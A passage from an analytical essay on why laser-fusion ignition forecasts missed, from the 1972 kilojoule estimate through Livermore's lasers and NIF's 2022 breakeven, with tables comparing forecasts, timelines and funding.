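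The 1972 paper also estimated that high gain would take about a megajoule of laser energy, and Lindl notes that this estimate had hardly changed by 1995. Once a target ignites, its gain varies with only about the second power of the shell's speed, so errors in the speed matter much less than they do for ignition. The same people using the same code had produced one estimate that changed a thousandfold and another that barely changed. This suggests that the ignition estimate was wrong more because ignition energy depends so steeply on shell speed than because of general carelessness. The high-gain estimate may also turn out to be too low, since NIF's best shot so far used 2 MJ to reach a gain of only about four.

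### What the lasers found

Between March and May 1976, Livermore used a small laser called Cyclops for the first laser-driven implosions by indirect drive. The targets produced about as many neutrons as the code had predicted. Lindl says this success was the basis for early hopes of breakeven with a 200 kJ infrared laser.

The team had tried the target in three sizes. In the smaller two, where the conditions were more extreme, hot electrons produced so much noise in the neutron detectors that the shots were useless. The team therefore ran its implosions in the largest and coolest version, which had little noise. This meant the code passed its test without being tried under the conditions in which the next lasers had to work, where hot electrons mattered most.

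The next laser, Argus, had two beams and delivered one to two kilojoules. Its users fully expected to compress fuel to 100 times its liquid density, but no target meant to exceed ten times produced measurable fusion. They also lacked the instruments to find out why. According to Lindl, they had no quantitative measurement of the X-rays driving the capsule, too little information about the hot electrons, and no record of the scattered light's colours, which would have identified the wave responsible for the scattering.

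In 1978 and 1979 Livermore tried many kinds of target on the 10 kJ Shiva laser. In some of them, up to half of the absorbed laser light went into hot electrons. Nuckolls recalls that this surprised the team, and calls it a "disastrous plasma physics barrier". The hot electrons' share rose abruptly with temperature, from one per cent in cooler hohlraums to 30–50 per cent in hohlraums only about a quarter hotter, according to Lindl's 2007 slides, *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF and the Countdown to Ignition Experiments*.

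The team eventually compressed fuel to 100 times liquid density by weakening the waves, but this was only a hundredth of the compression in the kilojoule simulations. The densest shots also tended to produce the fewest neutrons. Targets that shielded the fuel better from hot electrons let less of the useful energy reach it.

The remedy was light of shorter wavelength, which penetrates into denser plasma, where electrons collide often enough to absorb it. The 1972 paper had discussed this, but nobody then had a powerful short-wavelength laser. In 1980 physicists at Rochester found an efficient way to convert infrared light to ultraviolet, keeping up to 80 per cent of the energy, according to McCrory. When Livermore tried shorter wavelengths on Argus the next year, hohlraums absorbed nearly all the light and produced far fewer hot electrons. Los Alamos had instead built carbon dioxide lasers,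 which promised cheap power but had a wavelength ten times longer than that of glass lasers. One of them reached 40 kJ in 1983, but Los Alamos later gave them up because the light coupled so badly to the targets.

Livermore had planned Nova as a 20-beam infrared laser of at least 100 kJ. A government committee under John Foster, a former director of the laboratory, recommended dropping ten of the beams to pay for wavelength conversion. Conversion used up about half of the remaining energy, and the optics could withstand less of the shorter-wavelength light. Nova delivered about 30 kJ.

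Nova never ignited a target, but by the time it was running at the end of 1985, nobody at Livermore expected it to. According to Lindl, the laboratory realised in 1979 that it would not. The forecast that failed was an earlier one, that a 200 kJ Nova would ignite. It relied on a complicated type of target and nearly perfect performance, and the forecasters knew little about an instability that would have torn the target apart. Livermore instead used Nova to measure what an ignition laser would need.

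| Date | Who | Laser energy | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | Livermore's early hopes for Nova, according to Lindl | 200 kJ | Breakeven or ignition |
| 1979 | Estimates that Kidder reported | 100–400 kJ | Breakeven |
| 1979 | Kidder's model, with a strict limit on intensity | At least 1 MJ | Ignition |
| 1979 | Foster's committee, according to Nuckolls | Probably around a megajoule | Ignition |
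| Mid-1980s | Livermore, according to Lindl | 5–10 MJ | High gain |
| Late 1980s | Livermore, according to Nuckolls | 10 MJ | Ignition |
| 1990 | Livermore and outside reviewers | 1–2 MJ | Ignition and modest gain |

The last row is lower than the two before it because of results from Nova. Early in 1990, Nova heated hohlraums well beyond its original goal while losing less than one per cent of the absorbed energy to hot electrons. Hotter hohlraums drive faster implosions, and the energy needed for ignition falls steeply as implosion speed rises, so Livermore could propose a much smaller ignition laser.

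Part of the reduction, however, came from a change of goal. The 5 to 10 MJ machine was supposed to produce high gain. The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990) considered going straight to such a machine but favoured an intermediate step, ignition with a gain of two to ten. The review found that experiments and better computer models had "tempered the early optimism" about small lasers, and that no existing facility was powerful enough for ignition. According to Lindl, the committee and a second panel both recommended a laser of one to two megajoules that would demonstrate ignition within about a decade. Their energy estimate was about right, but ignition came more than twenty years later than they expected.

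### What physicists knew by 1971

Theorists had predicted the first of the harmful plasma waves in 1965 and several more by 1968. In 1970 a computer simulation at Princeton produced hot electrons. The next year experimenters at Livermore detected them in an experiment, partly by accident, while counting neutrons from a target that contained deuterium. When they swapped in a target without deuterium, they expected the signal to vanish, but the detectors kept firing. Kidder describes how they traced the signal to X-rays that only very energetic electrons could have made. The Cyclops team saw much the same false signal five years later.

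Also in 1971, the Livermore experiments and others in Germany detected light reflecting straight back from the plasma. A calculation published that year showed how an intense beam could focus itself in plasma and become still more intense. Hot electrons were already a problem in the Livermore shots, which used about one five-hundredth of the intensity that the kilojoule estimate would assume for the proposed implosion.

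Other findings came after the *Nature* paper. Bickerton warned about heat transport in 1973, the year of KMS's breakeven deadline. The severity of the hot-electron problem inside hohlraums became clear only between 1976 and 1979, as Livermore built lasers large enough to create the conditions for it. Designers relied mostly on calculations of how fast bumps grow on an imploding shell until good measurements came in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

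The forecasters of 1972 and 1973, or their colleagues, had identified most of what might go wrong, but they did not know how large each effect would be. In the debate over Shiva, Nuckolls and Wood suggested that some of the plasma waves might help by absorbing light, and Teller replied that they would more likely do harm. Teller was right, but neither side could have said whether the harm would raise the energy requirement by a factor of two or a thousand.

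### Steep dependence on an unmeasured quantity

The 1972 simulations underestimated the energy needed for ignition because they used values close to the best imaginable for quantities such as coupling efficiency and implosion speed. The energy needed depended on a high power of these quantities, and nobody had measured them under the conditions of an ignition attempt. The miss therefore had an identifiable cause, as the argument's second premise requires, and that cause is more specific than trusting a simple model in untested conditions.

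When a requirement varies as 1/ε^n and n is large, a small error in ε produces a large error in the requirement. If the true value of ε is lower than the guess by a factor f, the requirement is higher than the guess by a factor f^n. Coupling efficiency is itself a product of several fractions, including the share of light that the plasma absorbs and the share of the absorbed energy that drives the shell. Suppose a forecaster breaks it into three such fractions, and each turns out to be 80 per cent of its expected value. Each error may seem small, but together they cut the efficiency to 51 per cent of the forecast and, by Kidder's formula, raise the required laser energy about tenfold.

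By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who knew the coupling efficiency only to within a factor of two either way should have given a range for the laser energy that spanned a factor of about a hundred. Boyer's range at Los Alamos, from a kilojoule to a megajoule, was a fair statement of what anyone knew in 1972, although it looked uselessly vague at the time.

Steepness can make a forecast too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. In 1990 it worked in the laboratory's favour, when better measurements from Nova helped to shrink the planned laser. The 1972 estimate had little room to fall because it was already a best case. A forecaster who had started with a middling guess for each loss would still have needed a very wide range, but would have had some chance of overestimating the energy needed.

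Success on a smaller scale is also weaker evidence than it looks when a loss sets in abruptly. Livermore's code predicted the Cyclops neutrons correctly but was a poor guide to Shiva, because the waves that produced hot electrons had barely started in the Cyclops targets. More successes of the same kind would not have helped much. An experiment at higher intensity would have helped, even on a target with no hope of producing fusion. The shots of 1971 were closer to such an experiment than anyone treated them as being.

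## Forecasts of ignition at the National Ignition Facility, 2005 to 2022

The forecasts for NIF are easier to score than those of the early 1970s because some included probabilities. Livermore estimated the probability of ignition from large sets of computer simulations, once before NIF was finished and again just before the shot that passed breakeven. Outside reviewers gave opinions on the same experiments, usually in writing and with a date attached. The simulations were too optimistic at first, and after years of failure the official outlook became too pessimistic.

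### The simulated odds of 2007

In November 2007 NIF was about 94 per cent complete, and Livermore planned the first ignition experiments for 2010. In a prize lecture that month, Lindl described the target the laboratory meant to use, which needed 1.3 MJ of laser energy. In simulations where everything went to plan, the target yielded 19.9 MJ, a gain of about 15.

Real capsules and laser pulses never match a design exactly, so the team tested how much imperfection the design could tolerate. They listed 34 quantities that affect a perfectly round implosion. Nine described the shocks that the laser pulse sends through the capsule, and the other 25 described the capsule's layers, composition and impurities. The team gave each quantity a range of likely values and ran 10,000 simulations, each with values picked at random from those ranges. In 95 per cent of the simulations, the capsule yielded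 more than 2 MJ.

Those runs were one-dimensional, like Kidder's in the 1960s, so they could not include bumps. In a second set, the team simulated 60 of the randomly varied capsules in two dimensions, each with six different patterns of surface roughness. About 85 per cent of these 360 runs yielded more than 1 MJ, which Lindl counted as ignition, and about two thirds yielded more than 12 MJ. Breakeven with this target would have required a yield of 1.3 MJ.

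Lindl presented these runs as a way "to estimate the probability of ignition". The team varied the code's inputs but used the same code every time, with the same equations for how X-rays heat the capsule and how bumps grow. The 85 per cent is therefore the chance of ignition assuming that the laser and capsule stay within their specified ranges and the code is right about everything else.

Model uncertainty is the chance that the model behind a forecast, in this case the code, is wrong, as distinct from the spread of results the model produces. With 360 runs, the random error on a figure of 85 per cent is about two percentage points, or somewhat more here because the runs came in groups of six. A hundred times as many runs would have cut that error to a tenth of its size but would not have reduced the model uncertainty.

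A full forecast has to combine both kinds of uncertainty:

P(ignition) = P(code right) × P(ignition if right) + P(code wrong) × P(ignition if wrong)

The simulations estimated only the chance of ignition if the code was accurate enough. Suppose someone in 2007 thought the code had a 50 per cent chance of being accurate enough, and that ignition had a 10 per cent chance if it wasn't. The overall probability of ignition would have been about 48 per cent. With a 25 per cent chance that the code was accurate enough, it would have been 29 per cent. These inputs are invented, but a forecaster had some history to base them on. Livermore's code had predicted the Cyclops results well and the Shiva results badly, and NIF would deliver more than 50 times the energy of any earlier laser.

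Lindl replied that the codes' ability to predict an ignition shot in advance was not the key question, because Livermore planned 100 to 200 preparatory shots to measure the implosion's speed, its symmetry and the timing of its shocks. The team would adjust the laser and target until each measurement was right, even if the results differed from the code's predictions. The simulations then only had to show that the design could tolerate the remaining variation. Lindl also claimed only a "credible chance" of ignition in NIF's early operations, a weaker forecast than 85 per cent.

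This plan was sensible, but it could correct only the errors that someone had thought to measure. The design also had less room for error than its simulated yield suggested. Lindl put its energy margin, the target's energy divided by the minimum energy that would ignite it, at 4.8 for a perfectly round implosion. With three-dimensional imperfections of the expected size, the middle estimate fell to 1.5. The simulated bumps and asymmetry used up most of the margin, and the target would not ignite if these effects were moderately worse than simulated.

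### What outside reviewers expected

Two years before Lindl's lecture, Congress asked for an independent opinion. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that pays for NIF, gave the task to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. In *NIF Ignition* (Hammer and Bildsten, 2005), the group concluded that success in the early attempts of 2010 was possible but unlikely.

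Some of their reasons were specific to the design. The plan limited the laser to 1 MJ through 2010, and they thought that small unfavourable changes in a few calculated quantities would prevent ignition at that energy. They named the interaction of laser light with plasma and the growth of bumps as the two processes most likely to cause trouble.

Another reason was that physicists entering a new regime, as in almost any large experiment, usually meet problems that nobody anticipated, which the study called "unknown-unknowns". Hammer and Bildsten therefore thought it extremely difficult to predict how many shots or years ignition would take. They found nothing that ruled out ignition by the end of the first campaign, and they left open whether 1.8 MJ would be enough.

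The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the subject again in April 2010. According to its *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), independent experts still thought success unlikely at the first attempt, by then scheduled for late that year. This was only partly a second opinion, because five of the experts GAO interviewed belonged to the JASON group. GAO also found that Livermore had waited four years to act on advice to set up a standing committee of outside reviewers. The new committee reported to Livermore's director and would mainly review work after it was done.

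That October the Energy Department's under secretary for science, the physicist Steven Koonin, spent a day and a half at Livermore with a group of advisers. In *Initial Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, Koonin (2010) praised the laser and called the schedule "very aggressive". Much of his advice dealt with model uncertainty, but he gave no odds.

He wrote that the team should keep asking itself "How could we be wrong?" He wanted it to compare its results with a wider range of codes than LASNEX and HYDRA, its two main design codes. He also asked it to distinguish clearly between simulations made before a shot and those made afterwards, because a later simulation can match the data if someone has adjusted the physics to fit, and outsiders need to know whether that has happened. He suggested firing identical shots to see how much the results varied, and warned that the quantities the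 team was tuning might not be independent of one another.

### The campaign of 2009 to 2012

The National Ignition Campaign ran its experiments from 2009 until the end of September 2012. Its cautious formal goal, according to *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, was to build everything that precise ignition experiments require and, "if possible", to achieve ignition by the end of that period. NIF had opened without most of the necessary instruments, and installing and testing them took about half of the three years.

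By the summer of 2012 the campaign was in trouble. The Energy Department had asked each member of a panel of outside reviewers for the probability of ignition by the end of December. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised their answers as "highly unlikely", without giving a combined figure. The panel included John Nuckolls, the lead author of the 1972 paper, though he submitted no written report.

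The team's progress index, which would reach 1.0 when a shot released a megajoule, stood at 0.1. NIF was much closer on some measures. The compressed fuel had reached 85 per cent of the areal density that ignition required, but its pressure was only a third to a half of what was needed. The implosions were also slower than the 370 kilometres per second the design required. Above about 300 kilometres per second, material from the capsule mixed into the fuel and the yield collapsed.

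The codes had predicted that these targets would ignite, or at least that alpha particles would heat the fuel substantially. Crandall called the codes' failure the most important issue to address, because the team was relying on the codes to choose its next experiments. Even so, several reviewers were optimistic about ignition "within a few years".

Livermore's modellers later measured the codes' error by simulating the campaign's shots after the event, a much easier test than predicting them. *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* (Osolin, 2015) reports that even these detailed simulations, including the best three-dimensional ones, gave yields three to ten times too high. Ordinary variation in the laser or capsule could hardly explain an error that ran in the same direction across the whole campaign.

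Simpler simulations overestimated the yield by more. On 21 March 2012 NIF compressed its fuel more than in any earlier shot. A one-dimensional simulation gave 125 times the measured yield, and the best two-dimensional simulation published before 2015 gave 15 times. A revised three-dimensional simulation reduced the ratio to 1.5. The modellers got this closer match by adding effects that later experiments had revealed, so it is the kind of after-the-fact agreement that Koonin had wanted people to label as such.

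One of the missing effects came from the "tent", a thin plastic membrane that holds the capsule in place. *The long road to ignition* (Harris, 2017) explains that the tent explodes when X-rays hit it, and the pressure pulse disturbs the capsule where the two touch. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a later analysis of the March 2012 shot. In that analysis, the tent alone reduced the simulated yield fifteenfold, uneven X-rays alone eightfold, and surface roughness alone fivefold. Lindl's team did not include the tent among the 34 quantities it varied in 2007, so no choice of values could have revealed the tent's effect.

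The neutron count in that analysis corresponds to about 1.2 kJ of fusion energy. Five years earlier, 85 per cent of Livermore's two-dimensional simulations had produced more than 1,000 kJ. Those 2007 simulations were of a beryllium capsule and the campaign used plastic ones, so the comparison is not exact. But Lindl had described a plastic capsule as the main alternative, with a simulated yield of 17.6 MJ, and thought it looked "attractively robust".

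Distortions such as those from the tent explain only part of this shortfall. Even at 125 times the measured yield, a perfectly round version of the shot would have produced only about 150 kJ, well short of a megajoule. According to Crandall, less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than expected, and the capsule's surface vaporised somewhat differently than the models described, which made the implosion too slow. The 2007 odds failed because of several simultaneous errors in the physics.

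### "If" and not "when"

Three years after the campaign ended, NNSA commissioned a review of progress. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) quotes the main conclusion of the review, published that May, that the question was "if" NIF would reach ignition in its current configuration, not "when". The reviewers knew of no target design or approach that would guarantee ignition. NNSA set a goal of determining by 2020 whether NIF could ignite at all.

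The review attributed the earlier failure to codes that did not capture the necessary physics, and to people not appreciating this. In a passage that Harris quotes, it also criticised the campaign's management for working around problems instead of trying to understand them. Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of NIF's fusion programme, told Harris that the campaign had been like swinging for a home run and missing.

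Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, felt vindicated, having predicted in a 1995 paper that plasma instabilities and unpredictable magnetic fields would make NIF's implosions too uneven to ignite. In 2016 he argued that solid-state lasers such as NIF would not work for ignition. John Edwards, who ran the fusion programme at NIF, would not tell Physics Today whether he was optimistic. Physics Today elsewhere described the chances of ignition, at NIF or any other laser facility, as "dwindling".

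Warren Garbett, a British physicist who had served on the 2012 panel, was more hopeful. He told Harris in 2017 that people had often built fusion facilities expecting ignition, only to discover more physics and find they were some way off. But he thought NIF was "really on the cusp". Hurricane was also hopeful, for the more practical reason that his team could now see particular problems it had a chance of fixing.

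NIF met the Lawson criterion in August 2021, a little over five years after the review, and passed breakeven sixteen months later.

NNSA had not forecast failure, since "if" is compatible with a 30 or a 70 per cent probability of ignition. The review also referred to NIF's current configuration, and the 2022 shot used a different target and more laser energy than NIF's original design allowed, so the statement may be literally true. The reviewers knew that the codes had been wrong and had no reliable replacement, so it was reasonable for them to admit ignorance. The statement was still misleading as a guide to planning, because anyone who took it as a reason to expect decades of waiting or permanent failure would have been badly mistaken.

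Bodner's prediction was more definite and less accurate. He was right that uneven implosions would be a serious obstacle, but wrong that NIF could not overcome it.

### Why the yield rose so suddenly

The improvements after 2012 came in stages. The team first changed the laser pulse so that bumps on the capsule grew less, though this also reduced compression somewhat. One shot in late 2013 released about 14 kJ, more than the fuel had absorbed. Diamond capsules later replaced the plastic ones, and changes to the hohlraum reduced the losses from laser light interacting with plasma. Larger capsules then made better use of the X-rays. According to Kustowski and colleagues, by late 2020 NIF had produced a burning plasma, in which fusion supplies most of the fuel's heating.

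After the success of August 2021, Livermore fired the same design several more times. Kustowski and colleagues report that the results were extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsules and the laser pulse. To make the design more tolerant of these differences, Livermore raised the laser energy from about 1.9 to 2.05 MJ and used the extra energy to drive a slightly thicker capsule. The first shot with the new design, in September 2022, released more than a megajoule despite flaws in its capsule. The team then made the implosion more symmetrical, and the next attempt, in December, passed breakeven.

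Between August 2021 and December 2022, the laser energy rose by about 7 per cent and the yield by 130 per cent. This happens because fusion heats the fuel, and hotter fuel fuses faster. Suppose that each joule of fusion energy heats the fuel enough to cause another *a* joules of fusion, each of which causes *a* more, and so on. One initial joule then becomes

1 + a + a² + a³ + … = 1/(1 − a)

If *a* is 0.5, the feedback doubles the yield, and raising *a* to 0.55 adds only 11 per cent more. But if *a* is 0.9, the feedback multiplies the yield by ten, and the same increase, to 0.95, doubles the yield. When *a* reaches one, the sum no longer has a limit, and the reaction grows until the fuel blows apart or runs low. A real implosion is much more complicated, since *a* changes from moment to moment, but its yield rises steeply for the same reason.

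Yield is a poor measure of how far an experiment is from ignition. The late 2013 shot released less than a hundredth of the roughly 1,800 kJ the laser supplied, so NIF seemed to be more than a hundred times short of breakeven. But Jerry Chittenden, a physicist at Imperial College London who contributed to the 2016 review, told Harris that in some experiments the pressure at the hottest point was within a factor of two of what ignition required. Gaining that factor of two was hard and took years, but anyone who judged the remaining distance by yield would have expected a much longer wait than someone who judged it by pressure.

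Most of the 2007 simulations were above the threshold, where alpha heating had already multiplied the yield, while the real shots were below it. Because of this feedback, an error of a few tens of per cent in the implosion's speed or pressure could become a hundredfold or greater difference in energy. The gap in yields therefore exaggerates the codes' errors in describing an implosion, but not their failure to predict ignition.

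### The forecast for December 2022

Before the December shot, Livermore's modellers tried a different way of calculating the odds of ignition, starting from how real shots had fallen short of the simulations.

For the August 2021 shot and its repeats, a team worked out what combination of flaws, such as uneven X-rays, badly timed shocks and capsule material mixed into the fuel, would make the simulation of each shot match its measurements. The search required evaluating about a million possibilities, far too many for a full simulation code. Kustowski and colleagues describe how the team ran about 30,000 simulations covering eight such inputs and trained a neural network on them to imitate the code. The team then used statistical inference with this network to estimate the distribution of flaws that NIF shots tend to have.

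The team then had to apply this distribution to the new target, sometimes with only two weeks' notice before a shot. It ran a few dozen simulations of the new design and used them to adapt the existing network instead of training a new one. Finally, it applied the same spread of flaws to the new design and counted how often the fusion energy exceeded the laser energy.

The analysis was ready in late November, and the team showed its graphs to senior leaders at the laboratory, LLNL, a few days before the shot. The probability of passing breakeven was put at 50.2 per cent, against 17.3 per cent for the design of August 2021, according to an article that LLNL published after the shot. The most likely yield was two to three times the 2021 record, and the actual yield was 2.3 times the record. Brian Spears, one of the leaders of the modelling, said it was the first time the answer had been "more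 likely than not".

Livermore released its forecast only after it knew the result, but its accounts of the timing agree. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reports that Budil told the press conference on 13 December that the previous week's predictions had given a better than 50 per cent chance of ignition. The abstract of a later talk at Imperial College London gives the chance as around 50 per cent and dates the prediction to a week before the shot.

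The published figures do not all match. Kustowski and colleagues give 48 per cent for the December shot and 7 per cent for the August 2021 design. The difference between 48 and 50.2 is trivial, but the gap between 7 and 17.3 shows that the method's results still depended on details of the modelling. In 2025, Livermore's paper in *Science* gave the December shot a 74 per cent probability, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. The team had changed the model's physics after the shot, which raised the estimate from about 50 per cent to about 70, so the 74 per cent is not a forecast in the ordinary sense.

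One success cannot show that a 50 per cent forecast was well calibrated, because failure would have fitted it equally well. Kelli Humbird, who worked on the forecast, said at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The predicted range of yields is a better test. The model gave a range with a 50 per cent chance of containing the result, and Spears recalled that the result fell towards the upper end of it. Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots with the 2.05 MJ design also matched the predictions.

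The method addresses part of the problem that made the 2007 odds wrong. If the code leaves out a source of loss, the fit to past shots will attribute that loss to one of the eight flaws, and the forecast for the next shot will still include something like it. The forecast's spread therefore includes some of the model's error. This works only while the new design is similar enough to the old ones to have similar losses. The December target was a modest change from one that Livermore had already fired several times, whereas in 2007 nobody had fired anything comparable.

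The forecasts improved, but Livermore could not give a well-founded probability of ignition until about a week before the shot.

### Long Bet 605

One forecast from outside the field came fairly close. In 2010 the computer scientist Danny Hillis entered prediction 605 in Long Bets, a public register of dated predictions kept by the Long Now Foundation, which he co-founded. He predicted that by 31 December 2020 an experiment would demonstrate a controlled fusion reaction "producing more harnessable energy than was used to ignite it". He thought laser fusion was the most likely way to achieve this.

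The deadline passed nearly two years before NIF reached breakeven. Hillis was nearly right if only the laser light counts as energy used for ignition. The foundation implicitly counts it this way, since it treats the December 2022 shot as the event he had in mind. If the electricity used to power the laser also counts, NIF has still not come close to breakeven.

Hillis later said that he often judges correctly where a technology is heading but is surprised by how long it takes. The foundation wrote about the bet after the 2022 result had made it look good, and a single near miss chosen in hindsight is weak evidence of how well outsiders forecast in general. But Hillis predicted only breakeven within ten years, a more modest claim than the one NIF's director, Ed Moses, made to the same foundation in June 2010. Moses said that a working prototype of a fusion power plant might take ten years,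 and spoke of clean fusion power within the decade.

### How the forecasts compare

The outside reviewers of 2005, 2010 and 2012 were right each time they called early success unlikely, but this record was easy to achieve. Anyone who had predicted every year since 1973 that breakeven would not come within two years would have been right until December 2020, without knowing any physics. The reviewers' reasons are better evidence of skill than their record. In 2005 Hammer and Bildsten warned of thin margins, growing bumps and unforeseen problems, all of which occurred.

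Outsiders' longer-range forecasts were no better than the laboratory's. In 2012 several reviewers hoped for ignition within a few years, but it took more than nine years by the Lawson criterion and more than ten by the Academy's definition. By 2016 officials doubted whether the facility would reach ignition at all, although breakeven was less than seven years away. Both mistakes arose because no one had a simulation code they could trust, so people judged the remaining distance by the most recent results.

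| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer and Bildsten, for JASON | June 2005 | Success in the early attempts of 2010 possible but unlikely | No ignition in 2010 |
| Lindl | November 2007 | "Credible chance" in early operations; about 85% of two-dimensional simulations above 1 MJ | First yield above 1 MJ in August 2021 |
| Experts interviewed by GAO | April 2010 | Success at the first attempt, in late 2010, unlikely | No ignition in 2010 |
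| Moses | June 2010 | Prototype fusion power plant may take ten years | No such plant by 2020 |
| Hillis | 2010 | More energy out than in by the end of 2020 | Nearly two years late, counting laser energy only |
| Crandall's reviewers | July 2012 | Ignition by the end of 2012 highly unlikely | No ignition in 2012 |
| Several of the same reviewers | July 2012 | Optimistic about ignition within a few years | Lawson criterion met after nine years, breakeven after ten |
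| NNSA | May 2016 | "If", not "when", in NIF's current configuration | Breakeven within seven years, with more laser energy |
| Garbett | April 2017 | NIF "really on the cusp" | Breakeven after five and a half years |
| Livermore's modelling team | November 2022 | About 50% for the next shot | Breakeven, with a gain of 1.5 |

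## What the fifty-year gap measures

About fifty years passed between the kilojoule estimate and breakeven, but only part of that time reflects misjudgments of the physics. For more than eighteen of those years, the American programme had roughly the right estimate of the laser it needed and was getting it approved and built. The length of the gap also depends on which events mark its start and end.

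### Choosing the end points

The table shows the number of years from three possible starts to three possible finishes. Nobody has yet produced net electricity from laser fusion, so the last column runs to December 2026.

| Start | To the Lawson criterion (August 2021) | To breakeven (December 2022) | To net electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, Nuckolls's first calculations | 61 | 62 | 66 so far |
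| 1962, Kidder's programme | 59 | 60 | 64 so far |
| 1972, the kilojoule estimate | 49 | 50 | 54 so far |

Informed people count the delay from different starting points. Jill Hruby, who ran NNSA when NIF passed breakeven, spoke of "more than 60 years" of work in a news release carried by Publicnow (2022). The review article *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) puts the wait at about five decades.

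Counting from 1960 or 1962 gives the length of the research, not the size of a forecasting error, because nobody had predicted a date for ignition by then.

The last column matters only for people who promised fusion power. John Holdren, a physicist and former White House science adviser, estimates in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026) that NIF's record shot could have generated about 5 MJ of electricity, roughly an eightieth of what the shot consumed.

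Better lasers would close some of that distance. According to 商傳媒's *美新創固態雷射定案 每秒發射10次攻核融合商用* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, the American start-up Inertia Enterprises has finished designing a laser that would turn 10 per cent of its electricity into light, and expects to complete a prototype in 2029. NIF's laser converts less than 1 per cent. But even with Inertia's laser and a plant that turned half the fusion energy into electricity, the target would need a gain of 20 just to replace the electricity the laser used, and the record is 4.13.

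Holdren would bet against a commercially successful fusion reactor before 2050. If he is right, KMS's promise of a working reactor within five years will have missed by more than 70 years, compared with 49 for its breakeven forecast.

### Later forecasts missed by less

Forecasts from the early 1970s were also further off than later ones. The table compares four forecasts with the breakeven date of December 2022. The two NIF dates come from GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000), an audit of the project's early troubles.

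| Forecast | Made in | Expected by | Expected wait | Actual wait | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMS | August 1973 | End of 1973 | Under 5 months | 49 years | 49 years |
| National Research Council | 1990 | About 2000 | 10 years | 32 years | 22 years |
| Livermore's original plan for NIF | About 1995 | 2003 | 8 years | 27 years | 19 years |
| Revised plan for NIF | 2000 | 2010 | 10 years | 22 years | 12 years |

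The misses shrink partly because later forecasts had less time to be wrong. Dividing the actual wait by the expected wait gives a fairer comparison. This ratio is over 100 for KMS, but only between 2 and 3.5 for the other three forecasts. The popular fifty-year figure therefore describes the field when it was most overconfident.

### Secrecy and weapons work

Secrecy and competing weapons work delayed laser fusion mostly before 1972, so they matter mainly if the gap is counted from 1960 or 1962. In September 1961 Nuckolls proposed that Livermore explore an engine driven by tiny fusion explosions, but the laboratory was putting all the effort it could into answering a new series of Soviet nuclear tests. Nuckolls spent 1963 to 1968 working on nuclear explosives while waiting for Kidder's group to build lasers that could drive an implosion. As late as July 1970, the AEC's *Classification Bulletin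 WNP-35* (1970) classified work on compressing material with lasers as secret.

Some of the secrecy lasted much longer. In 1976 a Soviet scientist, Leonid Rudakov, visited Livermore and described an idea for indirect drive. Nuckolls recalls that Rudakov's hosts could not tell him that they had been calculating such targets since 1960 and had just tested one successfully. The Energy Department did not decide to release further parts of the work until December 1993. By then, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994), researchers abroad were publishing results that often duplicated secret American ones.

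It is hard to say how many years the classification rules added to the delay. Livermore had the key ideas from the start, but the rules kept out people who might have helped. Nuckolls calls the first declassification a major contribution to progress because it brought in laboratories from many countries. A university laboratory at Rochester later found the efficient way to make ultraviolet light.

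### Whether more money would have helped

Many fusion researchers blame the delay on a lack of money. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that fusion research in general was funded at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history. In his account, the energy crisis of the 1970s brought a surge of money, budgets collapsed once oil became cheap again, and the programme then stagnated for twenty years.

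Good evidence supports the claim, but most of it concerns magnetic fusion, which holds hot fuel in a magnetic field instead of imploding it. In 1976 the government published a plan for a demonstration power plant by 2000, which depended on building a series of test machines on time. Congress put the plan into law in 1980 as a twenty-year, $20 billion effort, but the government never carried it out. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean 2004) compares the plan's proposed spending with the much smaller budgets that followed. Dean adds that inertial fusion, which drew on the weapons budget, did considerably better.

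The yearly budgets in PPPL's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, a table from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, bear this out. Adding them up by period, in 1992 dollars, gives these totals for inertial fusion:

| Period | Total for inertial fusion |
|---|---|
| 1963–70 | $47 million |
| 1971–80 | $1.8 billion |
| 1981–90 | $2.2 billion |
| 1991–2000 | $2.7 billion |

The 1960s programme's total funding over eight years was less than the budget for 1972 alone. Spending then rose to a peak of $323 million in 1980, fell to $165 million in 1995, and rose again during NIF's construction. Funding for magnetic fusion fell further, from $667 million in 1977 to about $206 million in 1997, and did not recover.

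The reply to the underfunding claim is that even with more money, physicists could not have built the right machine before they understood the losses. Experience with Shiva in the 1970s strongly supports this reply. The forecasters got the 10 kJ laser they had asked for, and it still fell far short of the breakeven they had predicted, so a shortage of money cannot explain why their forecast failed.

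With a larger budget at that time, Livermore and Los Alamos would probably have built larger lasers of the wrong kind, because both were planning lasers with too long a wavelength.

But Livermore learned how bad the hot electrons were by building Shiva, so the reply goes too far if it implies that understanding comes by itself. With more money in the 1960s, Livermore might have built a laser of that size and found the problem sooner. Nuckolls and Wood were right about this, and it was part of their argument for the 10 kJ laser.

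The ten beams cut from Nova to save money might have made it a better instrument in the 1980s, but they would not have produced ignition. They would have roughly doubled its output, to perhaps 60 kJ, still only about a thirtieth of the laser energy NIF used in 2022.

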